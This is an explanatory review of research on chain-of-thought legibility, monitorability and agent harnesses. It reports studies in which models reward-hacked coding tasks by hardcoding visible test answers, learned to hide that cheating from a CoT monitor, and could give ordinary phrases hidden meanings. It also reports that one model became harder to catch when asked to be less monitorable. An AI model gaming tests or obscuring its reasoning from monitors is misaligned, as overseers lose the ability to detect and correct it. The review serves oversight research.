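### How much accuracy the game cost

When Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only for correctness, its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). After training with the prover-verifier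 game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model.

Training with the prover-verifier game raised accuracy by only half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report final scores of 60% and 80%, respectively, which would place the starting model at about 40%. The game therefore still improved the model's accuracy, but with a legibility tax of about 20 percentage points.

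The 20-point loss is a poor guide to how much accuracy models lose today when they are trained to reason legibly. The prover had to solve the problem and present a checkable solution in the same text, and Kirchner and colleagues say this may have made the trade-off between accuracy and legibility look worse than it needs to be. They also note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read. They used only one set of fairly easy problems.

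Kim and Lee later found a larger loss of accuracy in a smaller model. They trained Llama 2 7B with a similar game, and its accuracy reached 22.3%, compared with 57.0% after training for correctness alone. The model started at 9.6%, so the game produced about 27% of the gain from training for correctness alone, compared with half in the OpenAI experiment.

This might suggest that small models lose more accuracy when trained to be legible, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to tell. Kim and Lee's verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, so their two models were much closer in size than OpenAI's. They ran the game as a baseline for their own method, in which a separate translator model rewrites finished solutions. They also suggest that the game may have done badly because the prover could not reason before writing its proof.

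### Keeping the reasoning in one language

A more modest requirement is that a model reason in one language. The Chinese company DeepSeek faced this problem with R1-Zero, a model that it rewarded only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its CoTs, which were hard to read. For its successor, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

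language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the CoT

If English were the target language, a chain of thought with 900 of its 1,000 words in English would earn a score of 0.9. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward.

To measure how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained without the reward mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the language stable, with comparable mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. DeepSeek plots the results but gives no figure for the loss. It accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

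DeepSeek did not report the same test on its full-sized model, which has 671 billion parameters. The closest comparison is between R1-Zero and the finished R1, which started from the same base model. R1 scored lower on a Chinese mathematics competition (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). It scored slightly higher on the American competition AIME and much higher on a coding benchmark (65.9% against 50.0%). R1's training also included readable examples of reasoning, general-purpose data and a second stage of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legibility.

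DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions when it trained R1-Zero because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. This suspicion is close to the idea behind expertise reversal. R1's lower scores on two hard benchmarks are compatible with it, but rewarding a model for using one language restricts its method very little, since the model can follow an unusual line of thought entirely in English.

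### When the cost looks small because the benefit is gone

Accuracy alone can't show whether legibility training has worked. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used a reasoning model that cheated on programming tasks and a second model, the monitor, that could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's chain of thought. They then trained the reasoning model with a reward that was reduced when the monitor detected an intention to cheat in its chain of thought.

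The model behaved better after a small amount of this training, but after a lot of it, the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in the CoT. The training seemed to reduce performance only slightly. The CoT looked cleaner than before, but the monitor could no longer use it to detect the cheating.

Bakker and Anwar produced a similar failure in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it to pass visible tests while evading a monitor that read its CoT, then checked its programs with hidden tests. The version they selected for further study cheated on 86.3% of tasks and properly solved 11.2%. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. The model's CoTs often described a general solution, while the program just contained the answers to the visible tests.

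### Rewarding a chain of thought for being informative

Bakker and Anwar's own method rewards a model when its CoT carries information about what it does next, rather than when its reasoning looks good. The method aims to increase the mutual information I(O; Z | X), where O is the output, Z the CoT and X the prompt. This measures how much reading the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the prompt.

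The method samples several CoTs and outputs for the same prompt. It then checks how probable each output is after its own CoT, compared with its average probability after all the sampled CoTs, including its own:

reward = [log P(output | prompt, own CoT) − log(average of P(output | prompt, CoT))] ÷ output length

Suppose a model writes four CoTs for a question, and one of them leads to the answer "B", a single token. The probability of "B" is 0.8 after that CoT and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.16. If "B" had been equally likely after all four CoTs, the reward would have been zero, because a monitor would have learned nothing about the answer from reading the CoT.

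The average CoT could become more informative without the worst ones improving, so the method caps the reward for the most informative quarter of CoTs. Further improvement then has to come from the other three quarters. Training uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback about how to evade a particular one.

A model could still earn this reward by giving ordinary phrases hidden meanings. It might write "I'll use a loop" before copying in the expected answers, and "I'll use recursion" before solving the problem properly. The CoT would then predict the output perfectly while misleading an ordinary reader.

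Bakker and Anwar penalize a model when a given chain of thought (CoT) leads to different outputs than it did in the original model. In the original model, "I'll use a loop" usually led to a program with a loop. If the same words began to lead to copied answers, the penalty would rise. Keeping the overall mix of outputs close to the original would not be enough, because a model could produce the same mix while changing what each CoT meant.

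The penalty leaves the model free to write different CoTs, which can change its behavior. A model that hid its cheating can start to admit it or switch to reasoning that leads to an honest solution. In the programming experiment, most of the improvement came from the switch to honest solutions. The model properly solved 48.6% of tasks, up from 11.2%, and cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer CoTs alone raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught to only 3.9%.

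### The compression test

The most useful evidence on accuracy comes from Bakker and Anwar's experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They first trained it to write shorter chains of thought, since developers often want to save tokens. When every sampled answer to a question was right, they reduced the reward for responses longer than the median. They then applied the monitorability training to both this model and the original.

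An AI judge scored the CoTs for legibility and coverage on the same 0-to-4 scales as Emmons and colleagues. The monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two. Compression reduced it from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA. Monitorability training then recovered 56.3% of the loss while preserving 80.2% of compression's token savings. It recovered 42.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 23.6% on AIME.

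The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the looser of two limits on how far the model's behavior could change.

| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Original, then monitorability training | 49.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| Compressed | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| Compressed, then monitorability training | 46.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 |

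Monitorability training raised the compressed model's scores on all three tests, but they remained below the uncompressed model's, by almost 14 points on AIME.

The first two rows are more informative about whether legibility training lowers accuracy, because they show its effect on a model that had not already been damaged. Accuracy hardly changed. The AIME gain comes from only 60 problems and could easily be chance. MMLU-Pro had 6,191 questions, so a loss of much more than a percentage point is unlikely.

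The training made the model use more tokens, which format cost does not measure. On GPQA, the original model's CoTs grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115. Longer CoTs may also explain much of the recovery after compression, since rewarding length alone did about as well as the method in that experiment, but it did not do as well in the others. On three safety benchmarks, for example, the method made a different model's behavior easier to predict even though its CoTs became shorter.

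Two of the published examples show why extra reasoning helps accuracy in some cases and not in others. In an AIME problem about counting the points where a curve meets the axis, the compressed model treated one case like the others and answered 150. The retrained model checked the ends of the interval and got the right answer, 149. In a multiple-choice question about neural networks, both versions chose the right option, but only the retrained one explained what was wrong with the alternatives, which helped a reader but didn't change the score.

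The benefit was also small in absolute terms. Compression had lowered the GPQA score by only about 0.3 on a four-point scale, so recovering 56.3% of the loss meant a gain of less than 0.2. Two other AI judges found gains of about the same size. But a judge's rating of a CoT only indirectly measures whether a monitor could catch misbehavior.

The penalty that ties outputs to their CoTs also helped preserve accuracy. Without it, the compressed model's GPQA score fell to 27.4%, and its CoTs averaged 1,931 tokens instead of 515. The same reward can therefore lower accuracy slightly or severely, depending on how tightly the training limits other changes.

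### Does the cost depend on the size of the model?

None of these experiments trained models of several sizes in the same way and compared how much accuracy they lost. Kirchner and colleagues changed the size of the verifier but not of the prover. DeepSeek tested its language reward on one model. Bakker and Anwar used models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, but on different tasks. It is therefore still unclear whether the legibility tax grows or shrinks as models improve, and the available evidence is indirect.

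The closest comparison across model sizes comes from *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested six reasoning models on questions in 11 languages. Without retraining the models, it made them reason in the user's language by starting each CoT with a sentence in that language saying the model would think in it. On the AIME questions, this raised the share of CoTs in the user's language from 46% to 98% for the largest DeepSeek model. The table shows accuracy with an ordinary request for the language and with the added opening sentence. MGSM is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

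| Model | AIME, request (%) | AIME, forced (%) | Cost (points) | MGSM, request (%) | MGSM, forced (%) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 28.6 | 21.8 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 17.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 50.5 | 48.9 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B | 27.2 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 68.1 | 63.9 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | 25.5 | 17.0 | 8.5 | 70.2 | 71.7 | −1.5 |
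| Skywork 7B | 31.2 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 57.3 | 51.7 | 5.6 |
| Skywork 32B | 44.8 | 29.6 | 15.2 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 3.5 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks as models get larger. This is roughly true on the easier problems, but on AIME the loss in points rises and then falls with size among the DeepSeek models, and it is slightly larger for the bigger Skywork model. The smallest DeepSeek model lost only two points because its original score was below five. As a share of the original score, the loss was 44% for the smallest DeepSeek model and 33% for the largest, which fits the conclusion better.

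These losses probably have more to do with unfamiliar languages than with expertise. When the models ignored the request on AIME, they usually fell back on English or Chinese, the main languages of their training. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that making a model reason in widely used languages typically changed scores by only one or two points. A developer whose monitors read English may therefore lose almost no accuracy to this requirement, while a user who can only check reasoning in Telugu may lose a lot.

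Qi and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model to reason in a given language. As few as 100 examples in that language made it more likely to do so, but its accuracy still suffered. They didn't repeat the training with models of other sizes.

The experiments with different verifiers suggest a more worrying possibility. If models keep improving and the people who check them don't, the gap between prover and verifier will widen. Kirchner and colleagues widened it by shrinking the verifier. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father opened with repeated promises to introduce useful concepts and ended with the answer 385.

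This suggests that a model may have to give up more accuracy to satisfy a much less capable reader. The evidence is weak because a very small verifier may be unable to check arithmetic at all, which isn't true of most people. Kirchner and colleagues also say that better training settings might have solved the problem. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well, but its solutions were again hard for people to read.

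### The older pattern, in which large models paid less

Developers use the term "alignment tax" for the capability a model loses when they train it to behave as intended. Research on an earlier kind of training found that this loss shrank as models got larger. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used people's preferences between pairs of answers to train models with up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. The small models did worse on standard tests afterwards. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before without worked examples in the prompt, and about the same with them.

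A natural explanation is that a small model has too little capacity to learn the new behavior without losing some of its old abilities, while a large one has room for both. If legibility training works the same way, it should lower accuracy less in larger models, where oversight is more important.

But the two kinds of tax have different baselines. Bai and colleagues compared each model with itself before the training. By that measure, the prover-verifier game had no tax, since it made the prover more accurate. The 20-point loss appears only when the prover is compared with a model trained purely for correctness. A large model could improve on its earlier self and still fall further behind what it would have achieved without the legibility requirement.

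Legibility training also changes the reasoning itself, whereas preference training in 2022 mainly shaped the answers that users saw. The standard tests at the time mostly needed short answers that a model could produce without written reasoning. A larger model may have found methods that are harder to explain step by step, and its extra capacity doesn't make them any easier for a reader to follow.

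## Do checkable steps in agent software cost strong models more than weak ones?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reading the results. The software around the model is called its harness. It gives the model the task, carries out the actions the model requests, stores information for later, trims the history when the context window fills up, and may run tests before accepting the work. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists five core parts of a harness: tools, memory, planning, subagents (separate model sessions that handle part of the task) and skills (stored instructions for recurring jobs).

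### Ability and visibility

Some parts of agent software, such as a search tool or a memory, mainly make the model more capable by giving it information it would otherwise lack, and there is little reason to expect them to hold back a strong model. Other parts, such as a required plan, a fixed order of stages or a sign-off between steps, mainly give a monitor something to check. The hypothesis that formats imposed for oversight hold back strong models is about this second group.

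In real harnesses, the same step can make a model easier to monitor and help it do the task. *MAPLE* (2026) describes a harness for operating an Android phone. At every step, the model must compare the screen with what it predicted, give a reason for its next action and predict what the screen will show afterwards. A monitor could flag each failed prediction, but the model can also use the comparison to detect that its last tap missed. The harness also stores lessons from earlier tasks, so a change in the total score doesn't show which part caused it.

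### Answering sub-questions separately

In an early experiment, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model break questions into simpler ones, specifically to make its reasoning more faithful. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, one example question is whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The model could break this into a question about how many members each band had, then compare the answers.

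In one version, the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single text. In the other, software sent each sub-question to a fresh context without the original question, so any hint from the user that the answer was yes couldn't influence the count of Guster's members.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | Accuracy change with misleading hints (points) |
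|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CoT | 86.0 | 10.8 | 9.6 | −11.3 |
| Sub-questions in one text | 85.6 | 11.7 | 28.7 | −16.0 |
| Sub-questions answered separately | 81.8 | 20.5 | 33.6 | −3.6 |

Higher sensitivity means the final answer depended more on the written reasoning. Separate answers made the reasoning more faithful on all three measures but lowered the score by 4.2 points over 1,200 questions. Keeping everything in one text lowered the score by only 0.4 points, which could be chance, but hints misled the model more than they did with an ordinary CoT.

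The experiment used only one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, so it measures how much the format lowers performance but not whether the loss grows with competence. Subagents in current harnesses also start with a fresh context, and their results depend on how the harness divides the work. Hu and colleagues tested them on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from scratch. Subagents for general stages of software development, such as design and testing, lowered the scores of both Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but subagents designed for this task raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points, respectively.

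### Harnesses that strong models build for weak ones

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to build harnesses for weaker ones. Each builder was given 195 questions with answers and could write any code, but could not retrain the weaker model. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 questions from four tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want.

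GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a harness. With one, it averaged 76.3% over 57 runs and reached 91.2% in its best run. A harness designed by people scored 93.9%.

The harness parts that helped were specific to the tests. Harnesses with rules for handling negation, such as telling "least likely" from "most likely", scored 9 points higher on average than those without. Harnesses that extracted the facts of a story into a fixed structure scored 5.5 points higher. Forcing the model to write a chain of thought made a difference of less than one point, and the seven harnesses with an extra verification pass scored 9.7 points lower than the rest. Builders chose the parts themselves, so these differences may partly reflect the builders' skill.

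Scores also rose with the share of questions that code or fixed rules answered without the model. One harness built by Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question this way and scored 87.9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from taking work away from the weak model rather than from guiding its reasoning.

Five of the builders also made harnesses for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76.1%. It gained 11.0 points on average, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 26.2 with the same builders. Most of that difference is a ceiling effect, because Gemini had fewer errors to remove and the harnesses removed similar shares of them, 46% for Gemini and 51% for GPT-5.4-mini. Qian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between a model's room for improvement and its gain, but part of the correlation is automatic because both are calculated from the starting score.

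The score of the stronger model, Gemini, fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test, while GPT-5.4-mini's never fell. On questions about nested beliefs, Gemini's average fell by about four points from 82%, although it had plenty of room to rise. Yet the human-designed harness raised Gemini's overall score to 94.1%, so a strong model can still gain a lot from structure that suits the task.

As with detailed prompts, structure tuned to one model may work poorly for another. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one 30-billion-parameter model raised Gemma-4-31B's success on software security tasks by 24.5 points but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 12.2. A harness built for Gemma itself raised its success by 32.2 points.

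Other harnesses transfer better between models. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tuned one with Claude Opus 4.6, and it raised the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5's score on a set of agent tasks from 30.0% to 35.6%. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned one with GPT-5.3-Codex and improved all seven models tested on command-line tasks. The strongest, GPT-5.3-Codex itself, gained 8.4 points, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V3.2, gained 11.1. In *ExpHarness* (2026), small models gained less from harnesses trained with large models than from harnesses trained for the small models.

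### Simple and elaborate harnesses on the same model

The usual minimal harness in software research is mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that mini-SWE-agent solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Products such as Claude Code and OpenCode add file-editing tools, long instructions and automatic summaries of the session history.

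Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, all with their reasoning modes off. On 300 repair tasks, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, a difference of only ten tasks. Among the DeepSeek models, the middle ones gained most from OpenCode and the strongest gained 0.6 points. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where only the latest models consistently did better with OpenCode, apparently because the weaker ones couldn't make use of it.

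Few such comparisons measure how much scores vary between identical runs. To measure this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness.

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, passed 36 or 37 of those tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, it scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. The much weaker Qwen3.6-35B scored 1.8 points lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, though that could be chance. If anything, these results are evidence against the hypothesis. The largest drop on the 391 tasks was 8 to 9 points, for another Qwen model in OpenCode, mainly because OpenCode didn't continue responses that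 had hit the output limit.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also found little difference between agent harnesses in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in a simple loop of acting and reading the result. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in Triframe, METR's harness, which rates several possible actions before taking one.

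One of METR's runs shows how a plan can hinder a model. Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may have been reluctant to uncheck finished items on its list.

Strong models sometimes do worse in elaborate harnesses than in simple ones. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 75.5% in the simpler mini-SWE-agent and 69.8% in Claude Code, but the test has 53 tasks, so the gap is about three tasks per run. On other tests, elaborate harnesses still raise scores a lot. *Terminal Agents* (2026) compared mini-SWE-agent with SWE-agent, a related but more elaborate harness, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro in both. SWE-agent scored 21 points higher on one benchmark and 3 points higher on another. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores on a command-line benchmark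 range from 59.4% to 80.2% depending on the harness, although those figures come from separate leaderboard entries.

Elaborate harnesses have mostly stopped helping the strongest models on familiar repair tasks, but they rarely cause clear losses and can still help on less familiar work. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about oversight, because the elaborate harnesses mostly add tools and memory. Minimal harnesses also leave a simple record, with every action written as a command.

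### A loss in the strongest models

The phone harness in *MAPLE* comes closer to an expertise reversal. The table compares it with a simpler harness that has the same basic instructions but no memory or predictions. Many of the 161 tasks involve several apps, and some require the agent to ask the user for missing information.

| Model | Simpler harness (%) | MAPLE (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
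| Gemma4-26B | 14.3 | 28.0 | +13.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25.5 | 28.0 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 31.7 | 39.1 | +7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.4 | 60.3 | +6.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.7 | 59.6 | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 0.0 |

The two strongest models still failed more than a third of the tasks, so their lack of improvement wasn't a ceiling effect. *MAPLE* attributes the result to the stored rules, which steer models towards direct routes and discourage the exploration that strong models often use to recover from a dead end. Both of the strongest models took fewer steps with the full harness.

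However, Gemini 3.6 Flash completed only five fewer tasks with the harness, and the harness helped both strong models on an easier phone benchmark. It also lowered the score of a weak model, Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, from 29.2% to 22.4% when that model had almost no budget for private reasoning. The model needed spare capacity to use the extra structure, which fits the rival hypothesis that formats burden weak models more.

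### Plans, reviews and sign-off

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested plans and sign-offs more directly. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace compared a simple loop with two structured harnesses. In one, the model had to write a complete plan before using tools. In the other, it took turns as a planner, an actor and a rater who approved the work or sent it back. Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for more capable models.

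On the harder questions, the opposite happened within the Claude family. The rater design raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 56% to 84%, a larger gain than for Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. These figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures cuts Opus's gain to 14 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 gained 6 and 2 points from the rater design, which could be due to chance.

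On the easier questions, Haiku, the weakest model, lost the most from having to plan first. It scored 22.6%, about 23 points below its best result, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored around 84% to 85% with the same requirement.

The simple loop had different web tools, which may explain some of Opus's gain. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off. A written plan may have replaced thinking that a reasoning model would normally do in private, in which case it would add less with that mode on.

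Hu and colleagues tested a much lighter planning tool, a to-do list that the agent kept up to date. It slightly improved the results of both Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ProgramBench, though Qwen produced 40% more output tokens with it.

Dividing work among several agents also gives a monitor more to read, because the agents have to write to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the communication overhead grows faster than the number of agents. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) reports that the same study also found diminishing and sometimes negative returns once a single agent was strong. But in customer-service tasks, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent did better than several at every level of competence tested, so even the weakest agents tested did not benefit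 from collaboration.

That experiment also shows that a written plan can be a poor record of what happened. A planning agent gave orders to a second agent that controlled a database, but the planner couldn't see how the database tools worked. A strict audit found that the second agent followed only 25% of the planner's orders to change data exactly.

Reviewing a model's work afterwards interferes less with how it reasons. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*. The best overall was to have a separate model inspect the result and send its findings back before the harness accepted the work. This raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points on command-line tasks and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on software repair, and raised costs by at most a quarter. Repeatedly refusing to let an agent finish until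 it had checked its own work cost at least about one and a half times as much as no check.

Stronger models didn't consistently benefit less from independent review. Across the four review designs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained an average of 9.2 points on command-line tasks and 4.6 on repair, while the weaker V4-Flash gained 3.0 on command-line tasks and nothing on repair. Qwen3.8-Max gained less than its predecessor, Qwen3.7-Max, on command-line tasks but more on repair.

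Reviewing every step is riskier when the reviewer is weak. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a model reviewed its own proposed steps and could replace them. Compared with an automatically improved harness made of ordinary code, this self-review raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 1 point and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 4, but lowered Qwen3.6-35B's by 12. The Qwen model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and these changes were harmful on balance.

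In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Plus reviewed all the work, including that of the higher-tier Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max. A weaker model can therefore improve a stronger one's work without dictating its steps. The reviewer was checking for honest mistakes, though, and deliberate sabotage may be much harder to catch.

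## Does an imposed format still inform a monitor when the model needs less written reasoning?

A developer who accepts a lower score in exchange for orderly reasoning expects the text to help a monitor. The text is most likely to help when the model needs to write it to solve the problem. But models can solve more and more problems without writing anything down, and on those problems a model could fill in every heading of a required format without relying on what it writes there.

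### The necessity argument

Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument is that a transformer can carry out only so many dependent steps before it has to write a token, so the reasoning for a hard enough task has to appear in its chain of thought (CoT).

Suppose a plan to embezzle money takes ten steps, each building on the one before, and a model can work through only three steps without writing anything down. It has to write down a result after the third, sixth and ninth steps, and a monitor can read all of them. A model that can work through six steps has to write down only one result, and a model that can work through all ten doesn't have to write down any.

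The ability to solve problems without written reasoning is called no-CoT ability. As it grows, the necessity argument covers fewer tasks. Comparing a model's score under a format with its score when it writes nothing gives a minimum for how often it needed the text:

share of correct answers that needed the text ≥ (score under the format − score without writing) ÷ score under the format

The scores below are invented.

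| Model | Without writing (%) | Free CoT (%) | Required format (%) | Format cost (points) | Correct answers that needed the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 80 | 74 | 6 | at least 93% |
| Strong | 85 | 90 | 90 | 0 | at least 6% |

The format does not hurt the strong model's performance, but the model could have answered most of the questions without writing any reasoning. It may still use the reasoning it writes, but this isn't guaranteed. When a format barely affects a strong model's performance, the model may be good at reasoning within the format, or it may barely depend on the text. Researchers can distinguish these cases by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer changes, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did with sub-questions.

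### How much models can do without writing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses mathematics competition problems to measure no-CoT ability, which is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. It estimates how long each problem would take a person, then finds the human solving time at which the model gets half of the problems right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, gives AISI's result for Astra as 30.9 minutes. The result for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 3.6 minutes.

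AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training, which may have inflated its result. A later estimate was even higher. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. No model tested earlier had got past about six minutes.

OpenAI saw a large increase in its own tests too. Some of those tests required an immediate numerical answer, so Astra couldn't move its working into the visible answer or tool calls. OpenAI has no current plans to offer customers a mode without reasoning, which makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

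The figure doesn't mean that Astra can plan a crime for half an hour without writing down its reasoning. Competition problems can often be solved with a known technique, and Astra fails half of the problems at that level. An agent that sabotages a company's software also has to read files and respond to what it finds, which leaves a record of its actions.

No-CoT ability seems to come with ordinary progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track that progress with perplexity:

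perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(actual next token))

OpenAI's November study found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a CoT. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered further evidence that perplexity and reasoning without a CoT are strongly correlated, and called on all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, so a developer can't easily avoid improving reasoning without a CoT as a side effect.

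People also give stronger models harder tasks, so the models may still need a chain of thought for much of their work. But misbehaviour doesn't necessarily get harder with the task. A model needs very little reasoning to decide to write a program that passes only the visible tests, even when an honest solution would be difficult.

### Following a format on request

Even when a model needs its CoT, a format requested by prompt helps a monitor only if the model follows it. In March 2026, OpenAI's study of 13 models found that their ability to follow such requests, called CoT controllability, was very low. Larger open models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one model based on OLMo-3-7B. OpenAI considered low controllability good news, because a model that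 can't follow harmless instructions about its CoT probably can't disguise its reasoning.

Astra's results six months later were very different. OpenAI compared CoTs of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens, because longer ones are harder to control. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of its CoTs, while Sol managed 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. AISI's own test gave 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Control still weakens as reasoning gets longer, and 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models struggle to keep leaving out specified content over tens of thousands of words.

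In one example from the system card, a strange format did no harm. The models had to solve a physics problem about decaying particles while alternating capital and small letters in their CoT. GPT-5.5 spent much of its CoT discussing the instruction and then broke it. Sol wrote a bare calculation instead of prose. Astra complied from the first word, and its CoT still contained the formula and the intermediate values. All three models answered correctly.

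In another example, Astra was told not to think about the question at all in its CoT. The question asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse". Astra complied and still gave the right answer, which it could recall. A monitor would have learned something from the first example's CoT and nothing from this one, although Astra fully followed the instruction in both.

Higher controllability therefore makes a format easier to impose, but it also makes what the model writes there harder to trust, because a model that can put its assumptions under the right heading on request may also be able to choose which assumptions to list.

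OpenAI also directly asked models to be more or less monitorable on coding tasks in which they sometimes cheat. It then measured how much of the cheating a monitor caught by reading the CoT. The monitor caught about the same share of Sol's cheating whichever request Sol received. Asking Astra to be less monitorable made its cheating harder to catch, but asking it to be more monitorable did not make the cheating easier to catch than usual.

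This is the closest test so far of whether a developer can get a more informative CoT from a very strong model just by asking, and the result is discouraging. But the request was general, and a format that requires something specific, such as a list of every test the program treats as a special case, might work better.

### What a monitor can still learn from Astra

In OpenAI's monitorability tests, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer or whether Astra cheated. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. Most of the tests include no instruction for Astra to hide anything.

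Astra's CoTs were less informative to the monitor than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because they were shorter and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The shorter CoTs often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. On three sets of tasks, the gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer CoTs of equal length.

A format that makes Astra write more might therefore recover some of the lost information. The comparison doesn't prove this, because Astra wrote those longer CoTs at a higher reasoning effort, and text added to satisfy a template may contain less real reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer CoTs are typically easier to monitor, so a developer might consider running a smaller model for longer. Bakker and Anwar showed that training can also make CoTs more informative.

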